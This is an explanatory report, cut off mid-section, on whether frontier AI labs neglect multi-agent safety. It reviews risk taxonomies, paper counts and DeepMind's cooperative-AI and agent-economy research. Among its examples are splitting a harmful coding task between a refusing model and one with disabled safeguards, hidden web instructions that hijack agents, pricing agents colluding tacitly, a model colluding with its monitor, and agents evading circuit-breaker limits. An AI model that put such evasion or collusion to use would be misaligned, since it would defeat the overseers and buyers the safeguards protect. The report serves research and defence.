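# Whether frontier AI labs still neglect multi-agent and cooperative AI risk

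## What can go wrong when AI agents interact, and what would it mean to neglect it?

Multi-agent safety is the study of harms that arise from interactions between AI systems, and of ways to reduce them. Most research on AI safety has dealt with one system at a time, often with one user in mind. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic and placed none under multi-agent safety. These companies are three of the "frontier labs" that train the most capable general AI models. Companies have since put AI agents into wide commercial use, sometimes in teams, so the gap matters more if it persists. Judging whether it does requires some idea of what the risks are and what would count as neglecting them.

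### Agents and the people they act for

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Most agents now in the news are built around a large language model (LLM). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the mechanism as a loop. The model plans the next step, the software around it carries out that step (for example, by running code or opening a web page), and the result returns to the model as new input. The loop repeats until the task is done. A language model that answers a prompt and stops has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

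An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent may hand part of its task to another agent. In commercial coding tools, for example, one agent, the orchestrator, already starts several subagents and gives each a piece of the job to do in parallel.

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the actions of one affect another. They can affect each other through messages or through a folder that they both read from and write to. The agents can all be copies of one model. A company can run a thousand copies, and each is a separate agent with its own task and its own record of what has happened so far.

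What can go wrong depends a good deal on how many principals the agents serve. In a single-principal setting, all the agents serve one person or organisation, as when an insurer runs every agent in its own claims department. The insurer can inspect, change or switch off any of them. In a multi-principal setting, the agents serve several parties with different interests, and no one party has that control over all of them. Reid and colleagues draw finer distinctions between systems that one organisation governs, shared platforms where several organisations accept common rules, and the open internet, where there may be no common rules.

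In *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation judges that the single-principal case is still the usual one, but that ecosystems of agents from different principals are beginning to appear. Reid and colleagues heard much the same from a selection of companies in mid-2026. Outside coding, few had deliberately connected their agents, although agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents and calendars.

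### Three ways for a group to fail

The most widely used classification of the risks comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether people want them to cooperate. The paper's many contributors include some lab researchers.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Drivers making way for an ambulance pull to the right under the American rules and to the left under the Indian rules. In 40 simulated road scenes, the two models failed to clear a path 31 times (77.5%), while models without the special training failed twice (5%). Because the experimenters deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, the failure rate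 doesn't indicate how often real agents would fail, but the experiment does show that two agents can block a road even when each is competent by the rules it learned.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and harm one another or third parties. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly. When the parties' interests partly overlap, they count any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another, which includes overfishing as well as war. In GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of LLM agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

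Collusion is unwanted cooperation between agents that are meant to compete, check one another or work independently. The standard example is German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Margins afterwards rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues read the result as strong evidence that the algorithms, which were far simpler than today's agents, had learned to keep prices up.

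Reid and colleagues use terms such as "collude" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and make no claim about the agents' intent or understanding.

More capable models will probably miscoordinate less, since they communicate and predict one another better. Hammond and colleagues do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because greater skill can help agents pursue the goals that cause these problems. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes miscoordination as a "proper failure", in which agents miss their own objectives, and which common standards and better error handling can reduce. Conflict and collusion, however, can result from agents achieving their objectives. The paper also argues that under certain conditions agents will drift towards such behaviour whatever their safety training. That argument assumes that agents maximise a fixed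 utility, which may be a poor description of an LLM, so it is better treated as a warning than as a finding.

### What makes the failures more likely

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, by which they mean mechanisms that can produce a failure largely regardless of what the agents are after:

- Information asymmetries: one agent has knowledge that another lacks, as the seller of a used car knows its faults, and the difference leads to deception or to a failed bargain.
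- Network effects: small changes or errors grow as they pass between agents, so that after GPT-3.5 had rewritten 100 news articles eight times over, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from them fell from about 96% to under 60%.
- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of developers and users, can favour traits such as aggression or deceit if those traits win against rivals.
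- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can enter a feedback loop, as trading algorithms did in the crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make a believable promise miss deals that would benefit both sides, yet the power to make one is also the power to make a believable threat.
- Emergent agency: a group can have capabilities or goals that none of its members has, much as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could.
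- Multi-agent security: groups of agents open new routes of attack, such as a malicious instruction that copies itself from one agent to the next.

The evidence for the seven is uneven. Emergent agency has the least, and Hammond and colleagues say they know of no example among advanced AI agents. Network effects have better support. They include correlated failures, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, instructions or surroundings. These failures require neither rivalry nor cooperation. Differences between people give a human workforce some protection that a thousand copies of one model lack, and Reid and colleagues see no human analogue for a single flaw that repeats identically across a whole population of workers.

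### Why safe agents need not make a safe group

A developer who tests an agent alone learns how it behaves when no other agents are present, but adding other agents changes its surroundings. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks from AI, describes networks of agents that may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

Jones and colleagues (2024), whose work Hammond and colleagues summarise, tested how an attacker could combine two models to produce code with a security hole. The strong model has the skill but refuses harmful requests, while the weak model, whose safeguards the attacker has disabled, complies but lacks the skill. The attacker therefore sends the difficult, innocent-looking parts of the job to the strong model and the rest to the weak one. With Claude 3 Opus as the strong model and Llama 2 70B as the weak one, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared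 with less than 3% for either model alone. A person divided the work, so the experiment is more relevant to misuse than to agents that go wrong by themselves. But the strong model could have passed every test of its own refusals and still have supplied the skill the weak model lacked.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, claims only that the safety properties of individual agents "often fail to compose". Anderson's claim fits the evidence better. Many of the failures that Reid and colleagues examine begin inside one agent and then spread or grow, and an agent that resists malicious instructions also protects the agents it interacts with. Research on single agents therefore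 addresses some multi-agent risks even when it isn't labelled as multi-agent research, which makes neglect harder to measure.

### Two faithful agents and a hundred buyers

Collusion on prices is the hardest case for single-agent safety, because it can happen without any agent malfunctioning or disobeying. In a hypothetical market, for example, two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. Each of 100 buyers wants one unit and will pay up to 20. Buyers choose the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal. Each seller has an AI agent set its prices and instructs it to earn as much as possible.

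| Price of A | Price of B | Profit of A | Profit of B | Total that buyers save against a price of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 19 | 20 | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| 19 | 19 | 450 | 450 | 100 |
| 11 | 11 | 50 | 50 | 900 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

If both charge 20, each sells 50 units at a profit of 10 per unit and earns 500. If A drops to 19, it sells to all 100 buyers at a profit of 9 per unit and earns 900, while B earns nothing. B then has a strong reason to charge 18, A to charge 17, and so on down towards cost. Full price competition drives profit towards zero, and buyers save the money that would have been profit.

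Now suppose the agents set prices every day, and B answers any cut by selling at cost from then on. Undercutting earns A 900 once and nothing afterwards. Holding the price at 20 earns 500 a day, or 1,000 by the second day. If A's agent values tomorrow's profit at a fraction *d* of today's, holding the price is worth 500 + 500*d* + 500*d*² + ..., or 500/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 900 whenever *d* is greater than 4/9. A's agent therefore needs only moderate patience to prefer the high price, and the same reasoning applies to B's agent.

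Both agents have served their owners faithfully, without lying to them or breaking an instruction. The two may never have exchanged a message, in which case economists would call this tacit collusion. The buyers, whom neither agent represents, pay 1,000 a day more than they would if prices were at cost. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems can learn to collude because it is profitable, even if their developers never intended it.

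A test of one agent could easily miss this. If A's agent faces a scripted rival that always charges 20, its best reply is to charge 19, so it looks like it is competing hard. The high price becomes the better choice only when the rival can respond to A's price.

One objection is that the example defines alignment narrowly, as acting according to the principal's wishes. On a wider definition, an aligned agent would also care about the buyers and would refuse to keep prices up at their expense. Some writers use the word that way, and a lab could train for it. But the agent would then have to distinguish collusion from ordinary steady pricing, and an owner who switched to a less scrupulous agent would earn more. Wider alignment would therefore help, but it would still be necessary to study the market as a whole. Experiments can test whether present models behave like the two agents in the table,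 and Anthropic has run a pricing experiment with its own Claude models.

### Cooperative AI is a different, overlapping field

A price war is a failure to cooperate from the two sellers' point of view, but buyers benefit from the competition. Multi-agent safety therefore differs from cooperative AI, which Hammond and colleagues describe as chiefly the study of how to build AI systems that help people, AI agents or mixtures of the two solve cooperation problems. An AI mediator that helps neighbours settle a dispute belongs to cooperative AI, though it may not prevent any harm from AI. A method for detecting price collusion between agents belongs to multi-agent safety, and its purpose is to stop cooperation. Work on how agents with different owners can trust each other's promises belongs to both. A lab could have a strong record in cooperative AI but few results on collusion.

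Some safety research is also hard to classify as multi-agent or not. Several methods for keeping a powerful model safe use a second model to check its work or to attack it and expose its weaknesses. These methods depend on the two models not colluding, and Hammond and colleagues found very few investigations of whether that assumption holds. A paper that tests the assumption is plainly about a multi-agent risk, but it is less clear whether to count one that only uses a second model as a checker, and that choice can change the total number of papers.

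### Three senses of neglect

"Neglect" can mean that a lab does little work on a subject in absolute terms, that the subject takes up a small share of the lab's safety research, or that the lab does less than the importance of the risk warrants. A lab can neglect a subject in one sense but not another. For example, if a lab goes from no multi-agent papers out of 80 to six out of 200, it has ended neglect in the absolute sense, or at least begun to, but the share is still only 3%. Whether 3% is too little depends on how likely and how severe the harms are, so counting papers isn't enough to decide it.

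The third sense matters most for policy and is the hardest to establish. Hammond and colleagues call multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied", which sounds like neglect of this kind, but the reasons they give partly excuse it. Advanced multi-agent systems were still rare when they wrote, and the safety of even a single agent was far from solved. A lab that put nearly all its effort into single agents in 2023 may have had its priorities right. That split becomes harder to defend as agents spread and begin to interact.

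It also matters who else is working on a problem, because a lab's silence does less harm if universities or its own customers are solving it than if nobody else can work on it. The organisations behind the Cooperative AI Foundation's call expect market forces to take care of some multi-agent problems and others to "fall through the gaps".

Published papers are only one sign of effort in any of the three senses. A lab may test groups of agents before a release and report the results only in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. It may also assign staff to the problem or pay outsiders to study it. Some work stays unpublished for good reason, since an account of how a lab detects colluding agents could help someone evade detection. Counting papers can also overstate a lab's effort, because one employee among forty authors puts the company's name on work it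 may hardly have supported. Staff numbers and budgets would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them.

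## How did a 2024 survey come to count no multi-agent safety papers?

The zero comes from a September 2024 report by Delaney and two colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, who counted the safety papers that leading AI companies had published. They wanted to show governments and philanthropists which kinds of safety research the companies would probably do anyway, so that outside money could go elsewhere. The count was zero partly because the companies had published little on multi-agent safety, and partly because the report's rules excluded some relevant research from DeepMind.

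### How the count worked

The survey covers "safe AI development", which means developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. Delaney and colleagues excluded several related areas, including work on reducing the risks of systems already in use and "systemic" safety, which deals with the environment AI systems operate in. Some research on interacting agents could fall into these excluded areas, since many of the harms arise only when agents with different owners interact after deployment.

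Delaney and colleagues drew up 11 categories from earlier research agendas and conversations with experts before they sorted any papers. They included multi-agent safety because people outside the companies were already discussing it, so the category could end up with no papers in it.

A paper had to meet three criteria:

- Company: the paper appeared on the website of Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, or its first author listed one of them as an affiliation.
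- Date: the paper came out between January 2022 and July 2024.
- Subject: the paper was relevant to safe AI development, judging by its title and abstract and, in doubtful cases, by the rest of the text.

Delaney and colleagues chose these companies as the leading developers of advanced AI. They left out Meta and Microsoft, which would have qualified on some of the same grounds. They also left out Google Brain, Google's other large AI group, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

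Delaney and colleagues looked for papers in two places. They went through the posts on the three companies' websites by hand and followed the links to research. They also ran a program over arXiv, a server where machine learning researchers often post their papers. It collected papers from the period that had certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies, and they then reviewed the results by hand.

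In practice, the survey included a relevant paper if the company's website linked to it. Without that link, the paper needed a first author at the company and a safety term in its title. The survey could therefore leave out a university-led paper with ten DeepMind co-authors, or a paper written entirely at DeepMind whose title had no safety term.

Delaney and colleagues put each paper in a single category. When a paper touched on several, they chose the best fit based on its title and abstract. They also had a language model check their choices and changed some as a result.

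| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Make better use of human judgements in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a system reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities and tendencies | 9 |
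| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a system's tendency to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make systems report their reasoning and conclusions accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find inherently safer ways to build AI | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple examples of deceptive or otherwise worrying models for study | 1 |
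| Multi-agent safety | Understand and reduce risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm from a model that may act against its developer's wishes | 0 |

The two largest categories hold 50 of the 80 papers, while the seven smallest share 11, so one or two papers can change the order at the bottom of the table. One multi-agent paper would have tied the category with model organisms of misalignment, and three would have tied it with honest AI. The difference between zero and three therefore means much less than the difference between either number and 31.

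### From 61 papers to 80

The first version of the survey included only 61 papers. Errors in the code had excluded some relevant arXiv papers, and Delaney and colleagues finished a corrected version on 25 September 2024. Their original summary listed no papers in three of the eleven categories. After the correction, two categories had none.

The correction raised the total by almost a third, but multi-agent safety still had no papers, so the zero is less likely to be the result of a programming error. The correction doesn't answer the objection that the rules were too narrow, because it changed only the program.

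### The DeepMind research that the rules kept out

Delaney and colleagues raise that objection themselves. They write that their count of zero "underrepresents how much work AI companies are doing on multi-agent risks", and their examples of missing research come from DeepMind. The best known is Melting Pot, a suite of tests for tendencies such as cooperation in groups of agents, which DeepMind researchers introduced in a 2021 paper and expanded in *Melting Pot 2.0*. DeepMind employees also contributed to a review of cooperation in multi-agent learning and to a paper on norms. DeepMind also has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, which doesn't describe its work in terms of safety or large-scale risks, but Delaney and colleagues think some of that work is probably relevant.

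A footnote in the survey gives reasons why multi-agent safety papers are missing, such as a first author outside DeepMind, no link on DeepMind's website, or a title without any of the search terms. The only paper it names with a reason is *Melting Pot 2.0*, whose title contained none of the terms. A link from DeepMind's website could still have brought the paper in, so the search of the website must have missed it too.

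For the other papers, the reason is a matter of inference:

- The original Melting Pot paper dates from 2021, so it came out too early whatever its title or authors.
- The review of cooperation and the paper on norms probably failed because their first authors worked elsewhere, given that Delaney and colleagues describe DeepMind's employees as contributors.
- The game theory team's 2022 overview, *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, could have failed on its title. It could also have failed on its subject, since the team doesn't present its work as safety research.

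Searching titles for safety terms probably misses a larger share of papers on multi-agent safety than on most other safety topics. Interpretability papers often name their field in the title, but a paper introducing a test of cooperation may give only the test's name.

Even so, the survey also missed papers on other subjects. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared it on the forum LessWrong, where Arthur Conmy, who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research well, estimated that the survey had missed about half of that work. He listed three missing papers and two blog posts. He also listed two papers that he thought would belong if the survey defined interpretability as broadly as human feedback, a category that in his view covered almost any paper on training a finished model to be "aligned".

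Delaney answered that both searches had missed most of the papers on Conmy's list, and he agreed that this was a limitation. He declined to add them because correcting the dataset for only one company would have made the comparison between companies inconsistent. He also explained that the survey had followed each company's own view of what counts as a paper. It included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website presented them as a paper. It excluded Google DeepMind's blog posts, which Conmy considered comparable in standard. The survey therefore seems to undercount DeepMind's work more generally, and DeepMind has the most research on interacting agents of any of the companies.

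The missing papers would not have changed the result much. Delaney and colleagues cite four DeepMind-linked papers on interacting agents that were published within their survey window. Adding *Melting Pot 2.0* alone would give 1 multi-agent paper out of 81, or about 1%. Adding all four would give 4 out of 84, or just under 5%, which is generous because researchers elsewhere probably led two of them. Looser rules would also have let in more papers on other subjects, such as those on Conmy's list, which would have lowered the share again.

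Delaney and colleagues name no excluded multi-agent paper from Anthropic or OpenAI, so it is harder to attribute those companies' counts of zero to the survey's inclusion rules. They do mention that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which suggests some interest at the top but isn't research.

### Papers about interacting models in other categories

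Putting each paper only in its best-fitting category also hid some research in which AI systems interact. For example, the survey discusses debate under human feedback. In this proposed method, two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a human judge decides between them. Delaney said on LessWrong that a paper on prover-verifier games, in which one model writes solutions and another checks them, had gone into the same category. The survey also describes, under honest AI, a method in which a model splits a question into parts and passes them to other copies of itself, so that no one copy can easily tell a consistent false story.

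The survey's choice of category for debate is reasonable because debate is meant to help people supervise AI, although, like other methods in which one model checks another, it depends on the models not colluding. But someone who counted every paper with two interacting models would find at least one among the same 80, the prover-verifier paper.

The survey's other empty category, controlling untrusted AIs, was easier to explain. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that explicitly framed its work in those terms, so the companies had hardly had time to take the subject up. Multi-agent safety had a longer history. Several DeepMind researchers had co-written a research agenda for cooperative AI that appeared in 2020, and Delaney and colleagues drew on it to describe the risks.

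### Other counts of the labs' safety research

The survey's count of zero would be more convincing if another count, made under different rules, gave a similar result. That count would need a category for multi-agent safety, which some counts lack.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title whether the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, and found that the safety share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. These results can't confirm or refute the 2024 survey's count of zero multi-agent safety papers, because a paper on colluding agents and a paper on interpretability would both be counted as safety.

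A commenter on Finke's count pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website for its alignment research, which Finke had apparently not searched. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a new version. Anyone who repeats the 2024 survey by searching only the companies' main websites could make the same mistake.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 13 outputs from OpenAI, 14 from Google DeepMind and 21 from Anthropic. It labels each list "some outputs", so a company may have published work on a subject that its list omits.

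*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a second measurement. Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by six American universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "risk" and "alignment", then used a language model to remove papers that didn't fit. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. Unlike Delaney and colleagues, they included research on the risks of AI products already in use.

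They also credited the papers differently. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper. Under this method, a university-led paper with DeepMind co-authors adds to DeepMind's total, whereas the 2024 survey would have counted it only if DeepMind's website linked to it.

A language model sorted the papers into eight categories, one of which, "Multi-Agent and Agentic Safety", includes the autonomy of a single agent as well as coordination problems and conflicts between agents. A large count in this category could consist mostly of single-agent papers, but a small count means that there were few papers on multi-agent safety, unless the model put some of them under another heading. Strauss and colleagues report that research on the safety of agents was "notably absent" at the companies, even though commercial use of agents had boomed.

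This finding agrees with the 2024 survey, but the two counts are not fully independent. For Anthropic and OpenAI, Strauss and colleagues reused papers that Delaney and colleagues had collected. For Google DeepMind, they used OpenAlex, a public research database, so the check is more independent for the company where it matters most. They also saw signs that the companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons. Publication policy could therefore explain some of the absence of multi-agent safety papers.

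Strauss and colleagues also limited what they could find in OpenAlex by including a paper only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". Much research on groups of agents that play games or share simulated resources would be excluded. Their count is therefore decent evidence that the companies had published little on the safety of interacting language-model agents by March 2025, but it probably leaves out much of the DeepMind research that the 2024 survey also missed.

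## What has Google DeepMind published on interacting agents?

Google DeepMind's older research on interacting agents, some of which the 2024 survey missed, is mainly about cooperation. Since 2025 its researchers have also written directly about the harms that groups of agents could cause. Most of this newer work argues that these harms deserve attention or proposes ways to prevent them. Its researchers have also published some experiments, but these measure how agents behave in games and simulations and do not test the proposals.

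### From Melting Pot to Concordia

Several DeepMind researchers helped write *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda. Its lead author, Allan Dafoe, later joined the company.

Melting Pot tests agents that learn by trial and error. It places them in "mixed-motive" settings, where their goals overlap but are not identical, and measures how well they cope with partners and situations they did not meet in training. An agent that cooperates only with its training partners may just have learned their habits.

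Concordia applies the same idea to agents built on language models, which interact in a simulated world through ordinary language. An agent states what it is trying to do, and a component called the Game Master determines what happens and sends each agent a description of what it can observe. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that used Concordia to compare agents in five settings, including haggling, agreeing on a pub and organising collective action by workers.

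Contestants wrote only the software around the language model, such as its memory, so a richer team could not win by paying for a stronger model. The organisers then ran each agent in scenarios the contestants had not seen. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the contestant's agent formed the majority and had to keep cooperation going when a few outsiders joined. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent was in the minority and had to work out the others' customs. Some agents negotiated with moderate success but struggled when a task required persuading others or enforcing a norm.

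The contest is more about cooperative AI than multi-agent safety. Smith and colleagues chose scenarios in which cooperation was desirable and scored an agent by the share of the group that cooperated. A top-scoring agent might also be good at holding a cartel together, but the contest did not test for that. The results are also two years old, so the weakness at persuasion may no longer exist.

### The 2025 safety strategy leaves structural risks out

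In April 2025, DeepMind published a long account of how it intends to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) from seriously harming humanity. AGI here means a system that matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the risks into four areas:

- Misuse: a user instructs the system to cause harm.
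- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The strategy covers misuse and misalignment and puts the other two areas out of scope. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks partly because the category is large and each risk in it often needs its own solution. They also consider an AI developer poorly placed to act, because the solutions often require new norms or institutions. They add that their technical work will still help indirectly. For example, if developers can train a model to follow any target they choose, governments can set somewhat vague rules and still expect models to follow them.

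The strategy still covers some multi-agent risks despite the exclusion. If a model and the AI system that monitors it collude against their developer, both are misaligned by this definition, so the strategy applies to them. Price collusion is harder to classify. In the earlier example of two sellers, the high price would have collapsed if either agent had insisted on competing. Changing one system would therefore have prevented the harm, so the harm isn't structural in the strict sense. It isn't clearly misalignment either, unless the developer intended its agents not to collude. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas overlap and leave gaps.

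The strategy also mentions Concordia, but in its account of AGI's benefits. It presents the simulations as a social science tool that could help researchers study how misinformation spreads or how a market behaves.

Rohin Shah, the strategy's lead author, directs AGI safety and alignment research at DeepMind. By mid-2026 he was treating the subject as more pressing. He told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that agents create a new class of risk when they work without human oversight and take instructions from other agents.

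### Markets for agents

A different group at DeepMind addressed the institutions that the strategy had left to others. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to trade with one another at a speed and scale that people cannot directly oversee. They call the resulting set of linked digital markets a "sandbox economy" and describe it by its origin and its permeability. People may build it deliberately, or it may emerge as agents spread. Its permeability is how far events inside it can affect the human economy, and vice versa.

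Tomašev and colleagues think that, without a change of course, an economy of AI agents will emerge by accident and be highly permeable. They concede that a fully permeable economy that nobody designed would amount to agents taking part in the existing one, which makes "sandbox" a loose description. They keep the term because it draws attention to the alternatives. But a completely sealed economy would be useless, so the practical choice is how many connections to allow and who controls them.

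In one of their examples, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for different users, so they bid for it. The one that gives way receives payment in a virtual currency, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. This arrangement could settle many small conflicts without troubling anyone.

Markets where AI agents trade also have two obvious dangers. Tomašev and colleagues fear that a crash like the flash crash of May 2010 could spread from these markets to everyone else's. The other danger is inequality, since they cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If assistants negotiate thousands of times as often as people do, small advantages could add up to large ones.

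Tomašev and colleagues' suggestions include auctions to divide scarce resources fairly, "mission economies" that direct agents towards a public goal, and digital credentials that let agents establish trust. A separate currency for agents could limit the damage from a crash if regulators controlled its exchange for ordinary money. But no single company or user can control how permeable the boundary is between the agent economy and the ordinary one, because that depends on the choices of many. A company that isolates its agents may also lose business to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this as a collective action problem, which makes their diagnosis more convincing but their remedy harder to carry out.

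### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In December 2025, several of the same researchers extended the argument to AGI in a framework they call distributional AGI safety. They consider the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system.

The argument is that agents with different skills and tools can communicate and delegate, so a group can complete tasks that no member could complete alone. As the group gains more kinds of agents and better ways to coordinate them, it may become able to complete a wide enough range of tasks to count as generally intelligent. A developer who tests only the individual agents could miss this change, because no single agent would have become much more capable.

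Writing a financial report is a small-scale example of the first two steps. Suppose no available agent can write a sound report on a company by itself. A group of agents can still produce one if an orchestrator asks one agent to find the company's filings, another to extract the figures and a third to run the calculations, and then assembles the results.

The example supports the claim about groups better than the claim about AGI. An ordinary software pipeline also divides a familiar task into known parts, whereas general intelligence would require the network to find the right agents for unfamiliar tasks and recover when one of them fails. Hammond and colleagues had found no example of such emergent agency. If single models keep improving quickly, one may also reach general ability before any network does. The framework's proponents ask only that people take the hypothesis seriously, and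 they think safety methods for groups would be useful whichever route AGI takes.

They suggest several signs that a patchwork AGI is forming. The clearest would be a sudden jump in the problems that a group of agents can solve, especially if the group is also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely. Monitors could map which agents interact and look for a cluster that is becoming an "intelligence core". Other signs would be one group taking most of the available computing power, or an agent creating new agents at an unusual rate. Agents are hard to track because their owners can delete, copy and restart them, and because the agents can create subagents.

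### Four layers of defence

The framework's defences come in four layers, so that one can catch what another misses.

Market design is the most developed layer. Agents would trade inside sandboxes with monitored entry and exit points, and each would have a cryptographic identity linked to a legal owner. An agent would deposit a bond before accepting a high-stakes task and lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity became dangerous.

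Charges would discourage agents from harming others. Suppose many agents search the same database, and one adds text that is 95% redundant, making everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. That agent would pay a high fee, while one that added new and verifiable information would pay little. A very small tax on each interaction could also discourage agents from flooding a market with messages.

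The market layer also addresses collusion. Monitors would look for circular transactions and for supposedly independent agents that appear to fix prices. This could work when colluding agents trade with or pay one another, but it would work less well on tacit collusion like that of the two sellers in the earlier example.

The baseline layer sets minimum standards for each agent before it may enter the market. An agent must resist hostile inputs, keep a record that auditors can follow and stop when an authorised person tells it to. If the agent has already passed part of its job to others, overseers would also need a way to trace and halt those subtasks. Most of this layer draws on existing research into single agents.

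The monitoring and oversight layer handles problems that the first two layers fail to prevent. Agents may learn to stay just below any fixed limit, for example by spacing out their transactions to avoid triggering a circuit breaker. The framework therefore recommends varying the limits and keeping them secret from agents, much as companies don't know exactly what a financial auditor will check. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, would test whole groups of agents as well as single ones. Investigators would need standard logs of messages and actions to trace the cause of an accident.

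The regulatory layer would assign responsibility when several agents cause harm together. Company law offers a model, since courts can hold a firm liable without tracing every decision to one employee. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. Other rules would limit how much power a group of agents can gain and prevent owners from moving unsafe agents to countries with weaker standards.

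The framework has some acknowledged weaknesses. A market is valuable because agents can affect the outside world through it, but they can also cause harm through the same connections. Human reviewers could approve the most consequential actions, but a large group of agents might overwhelm or manipulate those reviewers. Safety checks take time and computing power, so unsafe agents may undercut safe ones unless customers will pay more for certified agents. Whoever runs the central identity and monitoring systems would also hold great power, and an attacker who took over those systems could switch off the safeguards.

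The layers would also be hard to enforce on the open internet, where agents can deal with one another outside the supervised market and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. They would better suit a market whose operator can refuse entry, such as a company's internal platform or a payment network that all members need.

### Traps aimed at groups

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) examines what attackers could do to agents on the web. A trap is content in a web page or other digital source designed to mislead or exploit a visiting agent. The paper groups traps into six classes by what they target: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory, actions, interactions with other agents, and human supervisor.

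"Systemic" traps are the class that targets interactions between agents. A false signal could send thousands of similar agents after the same scarce resource at once. A public signal could help pricing agents raise their prices together without exchanging messages. An attacker could deliberately cause either the correlated failure or the collusion without controlling any of the agents.

The evidence for the six classes is uneven. Franklin and colleagues cite a test on 280 web pages in which hidden instructions changed models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. They describe systemic traps as more theoretical and expect them to emerge as agent economies grow. Franklin made a stronger claim on social media, where he wrote that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes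 six traps*. A laboratory demonstration of one systemic trap would be consistent with the paper's more cautious description, but it would not show that such attacks work on the varied agents now in use.

### Selfish strategies in large groups

Experiments give a better idea of how current models behave in groups. The most relevant one, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from King's College London, though Joel Leibo, who worked on it, is also at DeepMind. It studies groups of up to 256 agents. An earlier study, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), tested language-model strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

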